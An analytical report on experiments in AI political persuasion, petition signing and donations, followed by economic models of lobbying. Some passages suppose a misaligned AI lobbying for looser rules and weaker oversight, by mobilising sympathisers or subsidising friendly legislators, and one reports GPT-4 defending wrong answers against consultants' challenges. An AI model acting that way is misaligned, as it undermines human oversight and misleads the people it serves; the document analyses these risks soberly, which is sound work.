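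Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found similar results in an earlier and much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to 19 different models about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average to 10.6. Some strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction, including *deep canvassing*, in which canvassers usually draw out the voter's own experiences in a long, non-judgemental conversation. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

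In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. In *Levers*, the instruction to use facts made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive but less accurate. In fact-checking, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others.

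False claims do not seem to be especially persuasive, though. In *Levers*, one model told outright to make things up became somewhat less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suggests that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. On this account, inaccuracy is a side effect of asking for many claims.

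None of this proves that the number of claims causes the persuasion. The 2026 experiment assigned speed and length at random, so it does show that those two together cause much of the AI's lead. But slowing the AI reduced the number of claims, made the conversation less enjoyable and gave people more time to think of objections, and any of these could have mattered. Even if the claims matter, they could work in several ways. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about what is on it.

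The results for the coached debaters do not fit easily with the simplest version of the theory. The debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase from about three to fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters must have been more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their claims well or responded more closely to what the other person had said.

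The experiments by Chen and colleagues are a bigger problem, because they found no overall benefit from the instruction to provide information that had worked best in *Levers*. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Persuasion was most strongly associated with telling people to do something, such as ring their representative or sign a petition. That may be as much a result of persuasion as a cause, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest this once the other person has started to agree.

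AI's ability to say a great deal quickly is therefore an advantage, probably in large part because it can present more facts. But the best instructions differ between models, so a campaign would have to test its own.

### Size, training and personal data

*Levers* suggests that a model need not be among the largest to be persuasive, so the few companies that can build the largest models may not control most of this ability. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

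The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far a possible reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a small campaign, or a foreign government that doesn't want an American company reading its messages, could do something similar without a large developer's permission. The same method added much less to the big commercial models, about 0.6 points on average.

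Personal data made surprisingly little difference. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial views and in some versions their age, politics and party, added about 0.4 points. This result concerns what to say to people, not whom to contact. A consultant who can pick the right 30,000 households would still be useful if every household got the same argument.

Conversation itself helped more. The journal version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message. *Levers* was a far larger experiment,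 so it could detect smaller differences, and it found the benefit of conversation with two models.

*Levers* combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions, and estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. With this combination, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate.

### Ten months later

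These effects fade, but *Levers* found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

In September 2026, 2,782 participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between humans and AI rated their opinions again, after 5 to 10 months and in most cases about 10. In the conversations that the researchers could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

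The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they repeated the original questions and analysed the answers in the same way. A common doubt about such experiments is that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. The follow-up helps to answer that doubt, because people have little reason to keep this up for ten months.

The remaining 1.9 points is a large effect for a single 14-minute conversation, and more than many campaign messages achieve immediately. But about six-sevenths of the initial effect had faded, which would matter to someone who hoped to change a country's opinion permanently. So a campaign consultant would want the conversations to happen in the last week or two before a vote. An assistant that people talk to every day could instead repeat its arguments, but these experiments did not test whether repetition would sustain the effect, increase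 it or just irritate people.

### Why candidates are harder than policies

Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiments on elections in *Nature* in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, about 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which was told to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the participant's political preferences, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

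The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron puts the larger effect at roughly four times that of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Other researchers had tested those advertisements on other people, so the comparison is rougher than a direct test. About a third of the effect remained after a month.

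The same team found larger effects in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points before the 2025 national elections. The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot, as Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported.

A new argument might change a voter's opinion more on psychedelics than on Trump because she has heard less about psychedelics. Suppose her opinion is the average of everything she has heard about a subject, with each item scored from 0 to 100. She has heard 200 things about Trump, and they average 20. If a chatbot tells her ten new things, each scored 80, her opinion rises by about 3 points, to (200 × 20 + 10 × 80) / 210, or about 23. If she has heard only 20 things about psychedelics, also averaging 20, ten new claims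 with the same score raise her opinion by 20 points, to (20 × 20 + 10 × 80) / 30, or 40.

People don't really form opinions by averaging a list, and these numbers are invented, but the idea fits some of the other results. According to Scientific American, people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. Chats about a candidate's policies worked better than chats about personality, perhaps because most Americans had already heard a lot about Trump's personality.

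Party loyalty is probably another reason. A Republican can decide that a particular drug should be legal and still be a Republican, but voting for Harris would mean siding with the other party, and friends and family might object.

The experiments in Canada and Poland don't fit neatly, because they were also about candidates. Voters there may have had less settled opinions. Trump was running for the third time, whereas Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate for prime minister in Canada, was new to electoral politics. Canada and Poland also have more than two significant parties, so changing sides may feel less drastic. These explanations are guesses, since Lin and colleagues did not assign countries or candidates' fame at random.

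The results on policy issues are more relevant to lobbying than those on presidential elections. Hardly anyone has an opinion on spare parts for water heaters, so a company's chatbot could probably change public opinion on them a lot, but a rival could reverse the change just as easily. An opinion formed in a ten-minute chat also may not matter enough to people to affect their vote, and a member of Congress would know that.

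### What the experiments leave out

Researchers paid participants for their attention, which a campaign would have to win. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour. There is some evidence that people found the conversations interesting, since participants in *Levers* could collect their full fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. But they had chosen to take part in a survey. Someone who gets an unexpected text about an energy bill may delete it, and may resent it if they realise an AI sent it.

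The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so none could say, "You know me, and I wouldn't tell you this if it weren't true," as a friend or long-standing contact could. Lobbyists often say something like this to aides, though usually less directly.

It is less clear how much the humans lost by having to type. Face to face, a canvasser can see when someone is getting bored or annoyed, and an AI can't overwhelm the other person with 294-word replies. But other research suggests that tone of voice and facial expression add less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages as text, and another in which good listening over video calls added nothing. Neither tested a long conversation in person, so humans may still have an advantage there.

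Participants could argue with the persuader, but nobody else argued the other side. In politics, the rival manufacturer would also make its case, and would probably mention who paid for the first chatbot, which might make that chatbot less persuasive. In an experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. But just knowing that the persuader is an AI does not protect people very much, since participants in both *Levers* and the election experiments knew this.

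The limits of these experiments could also lead them to understate AI's persuasiveness. They mostly gave the AI one attempt with a stranger, but in real use it could talk to the same person many times, look things up between conversations and learn from thousands of other conversations that day.

### Persuading officials

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can change the minds of lawmakers, their staff or regulators. This is the largest gap in the evidence on lobbying.

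The closest experiments involve either the kind of decision officials make or the kind of work professionals do, but not both. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), members of the public discussed political topics with a model that had a hidden slant, then divided up a budget. Their budgets moved towards the model's side even when they belonged to the other party. Legislators also set budgets, but unlike these participants, they answer to voters and have staff who can warn them.

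Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes how 72 consultants from the business consultancy BCG used GPT-4 to work on a business problem and tried to check its answers. When they challenged an answer, the model often defended it instead of correcting it, and argued harder the more they pushed. A legislative aide who asks a chatbot to check a lobbyist's figures could run into the same problem. This account doesn't measure how often GPT-4 changed a consultant's mind.

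There are two reasons to expect smaller effects on officials. They usually know more about the issue, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed participants, although it was still more than 5 points. They also hear from the other side. Both reasons may fail to apply to an obscure bill. For example, an aide who covers energy, housing and transport may know no more about water heaters than anyone else.

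The greatest difference between the experiments and lobbying may be that officials can check what they hear. Participants in the experiments had a few minutes to judge dozens of claims, and faced no consequences for getting one wrong. A committee aide has days, and can ask the rival manufacturer's lobbyist to look for mistakes. At the most persuasive settings in *Levers*, the AI made six or seven inaccurate claims in each conversation. That many errors in a memo to the committee would damage the reputation of the lobbyist who sent it as soon as somebody found them.

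A client could choose a more accurate model. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The client could also have someone check every claim before it went out, but that would limit the AI's output to roughly what that person could check.

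## Experiments on getting people to act: petitions and donations

A grassroots campaign works only if people act, for example by signing a petition or calling their representative. The same is true for anyone recruiting supporters, whether a client using an AI or an AI with its own aims.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that tested whether AI can get people to act. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a leading model instructed to get them to sign a petition without revealing this aim. Each experiment used eight real petitions, from organisations such as the Electoral Reform Society, which wants seats in parliament to match how people vote, and Compassion in World Farming, which wants to end the suffering of mother pigs. The comparison group chatted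 with an AI about something non-political, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

After the conversation, the software asked participants whether they wanted to sign the petition. Those who did could go to its website, where they had to enter their first name, last name and e-mail address, agree to receive e-mails from the organisation, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. They did not store the names, so they presumably could not detect false ones, but this is still a much stricter test than asking people whether they would sign.

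The AI raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, instructions designed to get people to act, and a partly different set of petitions. Any of these could explain the larger effect, so the difference doesn't show that models became more persuasive in six months.

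The researchers also measured some other acts:

| Act | What it cost the participant | Effect in 2025 | Effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | Name, e-mail address and future e-mails | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Leaving charity money with the petition's sponsor instead of redirecting it | Nothing | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Giving away part of a bonus of 50p to £4 | Their own money | +4.9 points of the bonus, or 8p | – |
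| Clicking up to 100 times to raise 3p a click | Tedium | +2.3 clicks | – |

These effects are in different units, but the AI seems to have had less success when the act required money or effort. The result for clicking came partly from a single petition, on child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant without it.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared the AI's effects on petition signing with those in earlier randomised experiments, including some on face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The AI's effects were similar and often larger. However, the earlier experiments varied widely, and these researchers paid participants for their attention, which a doorstep canvasser has to win.

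### Why opinion was a poor guide to signing

The 2025 experiment tested 15 versions of the AI persuader, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The researchers calculated how much each version raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. If the AI gets people to act by changing their minds, the versions that changed opinion most should also have produced the most signatures.

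The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The 2026 experiment compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

One of the eight strategies was to give facts and expert findings about the issue, the approach that had worked best at changing opinions in *Levers*. Another was to give facts about what one person's action could achieve. Others appealed to emotion, told participants they were the kind of people who act on their values, or had them imagine regretting that they had done nothing. *Implementation intentions* helped people plan when, where and how they would act. *Commitment escalation* led them from agreeing with a general value to making a specific pledge. The last strategy described all the others to the model and let it choose among them.

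The combined strategy did best, raising signing by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinion but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. In both experiments, the more people said they had learned from a version of the AI, the more it tended to change their opinions, with correlations of about 0.86. How much they said they had learned had no clear relationship with signing.

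In the contests between AI and human persuaders, much of the AI's lead in changing opinions seemed to come from how many factual claims it made. If facts about an issue do less to make people act, that lead might not carry over to fundraising or grassroots lobbying.

But eight strategies and 15 versions are few data points for estimating a correlation. By the usual formula, the 2026 result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to +0.8. The strategies also differed much less in their effects on signing than on opinion, which makes any relationship harder to detect. So the experiments are good reason not to assume that the best method for changing minds is also the best for getting signatures, but they don't rule out a fairly strong link.

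The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign than someone whose opinion stayed the same.

A campaign's choice of strategy may not matter very much, since even the worst one produced about two thirds as many extra signatures as the best. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the harder problem is getting people into the conversation.

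### Persuading and mobilising

Political scientists distinguish *persuasion*, which changes what people think, from *mobilisation*, which gets people who already agree to act. In the petition experiments, the AI did both. It changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from existing supporters.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose people rate a petition from 1 to 7 and will consider signing only if they rate it at least 6. The AI gives a man who starts at 2 several facts he had not heard, and he moves up to 4, which is a large change of opinion, but he still won't sign. A woman who starts at 6 already agrees with the petition but hasn't got round to signing. The AI suggests that she sign before she closes the page, and she does, though her opinion hasn't changed.

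An AI that was good at finding facts would do well with the man, and one that was good at prompting people would do well with the woman. That would explain why the best strategy for changing opinions was not the best for getting signatures. The pattern remained when the researchers checked whether supporters simply had no room to move further up the scale. But the comparison between supporters and others was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

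If the pattern holds, a consultant who wants calls to Congress about spare parts should start with people who already worry about the price of heaters, because an AI could get many of them to act without changing their minds. Suppose 2 percent of his 30,000 households, or 600, answer the first text and go on to have a conversation. If the 19.7-point effect applied to them, the company would gain about 118 signatures. That could be a lot for an obscure clause but would be trivial for a bill on immigration.

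An AI seeking support for itself could benefit in the same way. If enough people already favoured looser rules but hadn't told anyone in government, the AI could encourage them to speak up and would not have to convert people who distrust AI. This would make a minority more visible without enlarging it, and would help little on questions where almost nobody is already sympathetic.

### AI against professional fundraisers

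The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether AI was better than a professional at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the fourth study of their contest between AI and humans. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers were offered the same pay and prizes as before.

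Each of 2,888 participants had a typed conversation with a human canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the comparison group, an AI that talked about something else. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. This was also information, but about the effect of giving rather than the problem in general.

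The professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or nearly 7p per person, compared with the control group (interval 1.5 to 11.6). Claude raised them by 21.3 points, or about 21p (interval 16.6 to 26.0). Claude's effect on donations was therefore about three times the canvassers', while its effect on opinion was roughly twice theirs.

Most of the difference came from the size of the gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, while the average gift among donors was 12.9 points higher. Claude seems to have mainly persuaded willing people to give more, rather than converting people who had no wish to give.

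It is unclear why Claude did better. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven approaches the researchers asked about, with the largest gaps for helping them plan and leading them towards a commitment. But people who have just given money may rate their partner highly on everything. The study also had no version in which the AI wrote at human speed, so it can't show whether speed and length explain the lead, as they seemed to for changes in opinion.

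This task was more familiar to the canvassers than arguing about policy, because they were raising money for a cause their firm knew well. But they were still typing rather than speaking, and the sums were much smaller than the average of about £36 that AppcoUK's earlier donors had given. Part of a fundraiser's skill may be making a request of that size seem reasonable, and an experiment with a £1 bonus does not test this.

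The study's economics were also very unlike those of a real appeal. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23 and raised less than 7p extra. The AI's time cost far less and raised an extra 21p, but paying the participant for ten minutes at the usual rate of £12 an hour still cost £2. A charity could not make money by paying people to listen. It would need people willing to talk without being paid, and they might respond quite differently.

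In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The difference between them was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +5.0.

It matters less that persuasion fades when the goal is a single act rather than a lasting opinion. Save the Children keeps the 21p even if the donor loses interest the next day, and a signature still counts after the signer has forgotten the argument. But an organisation that needs the same people to act again would probably have to persuade them again.

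### From cheap acts to costly ones

A political movement needs some people to do much more than sign petitions, such as volunteer when it's inconvenient, donate every month, go to protests, or risk their jobs by leaking a document. There seem to be no experiments yet in which AI asks people to do anything like this. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask slightly more of people than a signature, or from studies in commercial settings.

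In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave the AI a harder comparison. The comparison group read cards arguing for one side of a policy, instead of chatting about something irrelevant. About 34 percent of them were willing to sign a petition on that side, compared with 39 to 40 percent of those who talked to Gemini 3 Pro. When asked to donate part of a bonus of about £3, some 12 percent of the card readers and 15 percent of those who talked to the AI agreed, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the AI had a clear advantage over a few written arguments when the act was free, but not when it cost money. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, made it use them much more often but did not clearly increase signatures or donations.

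The amount at stake was much larger in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026). Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another person, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. This may be weak evidence of how generous an AI could make someone if it tried, since giving advice differs from asking for money. Each group also had only about 150 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

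Shopping experiments show how far an AI can redirect a choice people are already going to make. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a free one from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when they used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people about the chatbot lowered its figure only to 55.5 percent, which was not a significant change.

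Then the researchers offered everyone $1 in exchange for the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between those the chatbot had tried to persuade and those who had used the search engine. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion was more than superficial, because people valued the promoted books as much as others valued theirs. The chatbot strongly influenced which book people took, but it did not make them detectably more willing to give up $1 to keep it. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash.

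Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a trial on 100 real shopping and business websites with 14.8 million visitors, in which an AI sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent over having no agent. On 20 sites that also had human sales staff, 11.26 percent of visitors who chatted with the AI bought something, made a booking or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with a person. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the agent, so the result needs independent confirmation. But it fits the pattern in the petition experiments, because people who visit a furniture shop's website are already thinking about furniture.

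AI has been less effective at getting people to do something they would rather avoid. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both people and a voice AI to call borrowers who had missed a payment. For some loans, the lender randomly assigned either the AI or a person to make the calls in the first days. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers had. Human callers then took over all the cases and closed most of the gap, but a small part of it remained a year later.

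Borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less shameful than breaking one to a person. If so, AI would be at a serious disadvantage in recruiting volunteers. Someone who has told a friend that she will hand out leaflets may go mainly to avoid letting the friend down.

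The lender's AI dates from around 2021 and was far less capable than current models, so the size of the gap is out of date. Voice systems based on language models have since improved, but *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) found that one such system came close to human sellers on the routine parts of a call and did worse at persuasion. The point about promises could still hold as these systems improve, because it depends on how people regard machines, not on how well the machines talk. The Save the Children study does not settle the question, because nobody told participants whether they were talking to an AI, and they donated a moment later, with no time to break a promise.

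There is better evidence that people later act on an AI's suggestions when those suggestions are for their own benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), British adults spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent said they had followed its advice. More than 60 percent said so even when the advice concerned something consequential, or was hard to reverse or time-consuming. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, since 59.5 percent of a control group that had only talked about hobbies also reported following advice. They are also self-reported. Still, the gap of 16 points suggests that a single conversation can affect what people do weeks afterwards.

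Political recruiters usually ask people to do something that benefits a cause more than it benefits them. The experiments on petitions and donations tested only conversations of a few minutes with an AI the participants didn't know. An AI may be more persuasive with its regular users, some of whom have already campaigned for a chatbot they were attached to.

Signing a petition could also lead people to do more for a cause. Everyone who signed one in the experiments agreed to receive e-mails from its sponsor, which can then invite them to a meeting and ask those who come to volunteer. Campaigners have long recruited this way, and an AI could hold a separate conversation with each person at every step. But some people drop out at each step. If a tenth of signers came to a meeting and a tenth of those became regular volunteers, the consultant's 118 extra signatures would yield about one volunteer.

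## What lobbyists are paid for: models and earnings records

Signatures help the water-heater company only if someone can get them to the people who decide. The company pays its lobbyist to do this, among other things, and researchers disagree about which part of her work gives her influence. According to the four main accounts, she supplies money or favours, persuasive information, free labour for legislators who already agree with her, or an assurance that her client's request deserves attention. Research and drafting matter a lot in some accounts and very little in others, so the accounts imply different effects if AI made both almost free.

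### Money and favours

In exchange theories, the lobbyist arranges a trade. The client gives campaign contributions or other help, and the legislator gives a vote, or time and effort. No court will enforce such a deal, so either side could take the benefit and give nothing in return. Theorists have suggested that trust and repeated dealings keep both sides to the deal, or that clients give part of their help before the vote and the rest after it.

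Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that much lobbying works this way, because the sums are small. They cite an analysis of the 1985 farm bill in which farm groups apparently won votes by giving $180 more than usual. Interest groups also gave mostly to legislators who already agreed with them, and legislators' offices welcomed think tanks and charities that had no money to give. These figures predate super PACs, political funds that have been able to accept unlimited donations since 2010.

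Cheap research would change little here, because it wouldn't make contributions any cheaper, though clients who saved money on memos might give more.

### Persuasive information

In persuasion theories, a lobbyist changes what a legislator believes, such as how a clause will affect her district or what her voters think of it. But the lobbyist has a reason to exaggerate. The legislator can still learn something if she can check the claim, if her interests are close to the client's, or if the message cost so much that nobody would send it without a good case.

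Cheap research would make claims easier to check, but paying for a study would no longer show how much a company cares about an issue. When a study of the spare-parts clause costs $200,000, a committee aide can infer that the company paying for it expects the clause to hurt. The aide couldn't infer this if an AI could write the study for $20, because every company with a mild dislike of the clause could send one.

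Hall and Deardorff's main objection to these theories is that lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, whose minds don't need changing. They expect lobbyists to try to change minds mainly when the legislator doesn't care much about the issue, there will be a public vote, and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is fairly uncommon, since legislators settle much of a bill's content in committee or in private. If they are right, AI's lead over human persuaders in conversations with strangers matters less for lobbying than it seems to, though it could still matter just before a close vote.

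### Free labour for allies

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is mostly a *legislative subsidy*, meaning that lobbyists do work for legislators who already want what the client wants. To influence a bill, a legislator has to write amendments, negotiate and find supporters, and her office has time to do this for only some of the issues she cares about. The lobbyist reduces the work her office must do to pursue one of her aims, without changing those aims.

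Suppose a committee member who opposes the spare-parts clause has 100 hours of staff time a month, and her office normally spends 20 of them on the energy bill. The lobbyist then writes a speech that would have taken the staff ten hours, so the office in effect has 110 hours. If it divides its time in the same proportions as before, the energy bill gets 22 hours, a gain of two for the lobbyist's issue. The same speech would add six hours if she wrote it for an ally whose office already spends 60 on the bill. This is why the theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, which looks odd if their job is to change minds.

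Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because an office has to put in some effort of its own to use a lobbyist's help. Suppose the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour the staff spend on the energy bill. If they still spend 20 hours, the bill gets 40. If the offer leads them to move another five hours to it, the bill gets 50, and the time they spend on everything else falls from 80 hours to 75. The legislator is doing only what she wants, but constituents who care about her other issues get less of her office's time.

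On this account, an AI that could write speeches and amendments for every sympathetic office in Congress would have a lot of influence, at least at first. But those offices can use AI too. If a subscription gave the committee member the equivalent of 1,000 extra hours of drafting, the lobbyist's ten hours would add only about 1 percent to what she had. Political intelligence, such as which members are wavering and why, would stay scarce. So would things a lobbyist can't supply, such as the right to offer an amendment and the member's standing with her colleagues.

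Free drafting would help small charities, but it would also weaken one of their advantages, since public interest groups without money often get access to legislators by offering good research. Groups that had earned a reputation for accuracy would still have it.

Lobbyists can gain influence through a subsidy without bribing legislators or changing their minds. Hall and Deardorff point out that a legislator who gets this kind of help feels grateful, not pressured, and faces no obvious ethical test. A misaligned AI that wanted weaker oversight could therefore look for legislators who already wanted the same and do more work for them than anyone else did.

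### Vouching for a client

A busy legislator may need help deciding which requests deserve her time. Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, model the lobbyist as someone who sells this judgement. In the model, a client wants a favour from a politician. The client and the lobbyist know how far granting it would serve the politician's own interests. She doesn't, but she can find out by spending time investigating. The client can hire the lobbyist or approach the politician directly, and she then either investigates or decides based on who contacted her.

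Suppose a request's merits are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the politician wants to grant requests that score at least 60. The average request scores 50, so she would refuse if she knew nothing else. In the model, a lobbyist who cares only about money ends up representing every client whose request scores above 20. Those requests average exactly 60 and only half of them deserve the favour, so the politician is still undecided when he supports one. She would have learned just as much if the client had approached her directly, so the lobbyist can't charge more than it costs him to make contact.

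Promising to be more selective wouldn't help the lobbyist. If the politician believed the promise, his support would become valuable to undeserving clients. He would then have a strong incentive to take their money, so she would stop believing him.

A lobbyist who also cares about the outcome can earn more than one who cares only about money. He may share the politician's ideology, or he may have worked for her and not want to embarrass her. Suppose he agrees that requests should score at least 60, but will bring one that scores as low as 50 for a high enough fee. Of the requests he brings, 80 percent now deserve the favour, so the politician grants them whenever she is too busy to investigate, and clients will pay for that.

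Cheap AI could make this service less necessary. If the politician's staff can check a request in a minute, they don't need anyone to vouch for it. But some relevant facts are private, such as what it would really cost the heater company to stock the parts.

Cheap AI would also make requests easier to send. In the model, the politician's chance of granting a direct request without investigating it is proportional to the cost of lobbying her, because that cost discourages undeserving clients. If the cost falls by nine-tenths, so does the chance. The selective lobbyist's clients do as well as before, because she relies on his judgement, not the cost, to screen them. Free drafting could make it much harder for strangers to get a favour without affecting trusted lobbyists.

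An AI lobbyist that works for anyone with a subscription is like the lobbyist who cares only about money. It would be worth more only if it turned away some paying clients and politicians knew that it did.

### Reputation as a bond

The gatekeeper model covers a single request, but most lobbyists deal with the same offices for years. That gives even a lobbyist who cares only about money a reason to be honest, because Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a career on Capitol Hill.

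An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong that reason might be. Let *V* be the yearly value to a lobbyist of being trusted, *G* her one-time gain from misleading an aide, and *d* the weight she gives to next year compared with this one. If she misleads the aide and loses that trust for good, she gives up *dV* next year, *d*²*V* the year after, and so on. These losses add up to *dV*/(1 − *d*), so she stays honest if

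*G* ≤ *dV*/(1 − *d*).

With *V* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9/0.1, or 90. If each unit is $10,000, trust is worth $100,000 a year to her, and she stays honest unless she could gain more than $900,000 by misleading the aide, because lying would lose her a reputation worth that much.

The bond falls to 10 if she expects to retire soon and *d* is 0.5. It falls to 30 if aides catch only one lie in three, so AI that made figures easier to check could help keep lobbyists honest. If the aide stops trusting her for just one year, the bond is 9.

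*V* would be zero for an AI without a lasting identity. If a client starts a new copy for each job and deletes it afterwards, nobody can trust or distrust that copy next year, so it has nothing to lose by lying. Its training might still make it honest, but the aide would have no bond to rely on.

A company that puts its name on every copy of its AI has something to lose if one of them lies. If 1,000 copies each benefit from trust worth 10 a year, and one lie would destroy all of it, the company's bond is 90,000, which gives it a strong reason to keep its copies honest. The bond restrains the copies only if they care about the company's name or the company can control them, and neither may be true of a misaligned AI. The bond is also much smaller if the company can start again under a new name.

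### When a senator leaves

Disclosure reports give some evidence about which of these services clients pay for. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010) studied former congressional staff who worked as lobbyists between 1998 and 2008. When a senator retires, dies or loses an election, lobbyists who used to work for that senator keep their knowledge of procedure but lose a connection to someone in power, so their earnings afterward help show whether clients were paying for the knowledge or the connection.

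When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 percent compared with that of other former staff from the same party and chamber whose old employers had stayed. For a typical lobbyist, this was a loss of about $182,000 a year in income from the contracts they worked on, not in salary. Revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the departure and was still about 20 percent lower three years later.

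The loss depended on how powerful the politician had been. Lobbyists connected to a senator on the Finance Committee lost 36 percent, and those connected to a senator on the Appropriations Committee lost 31 percent. Lobbyists connected to a departing member of the House of Representatives had no clear loss on average, but those connected to a member of Ways and Means, the House committee that writes tax law, lost 35 percent. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found no clear loss when the departing politician had served on none of the major budget committees.

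This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections, but about three-quarters of the revenue remained, so they evidently pay for other things too. Some of the remaining revenue probably came from connections to other people, which the study did not count, and some may have come from expertise.

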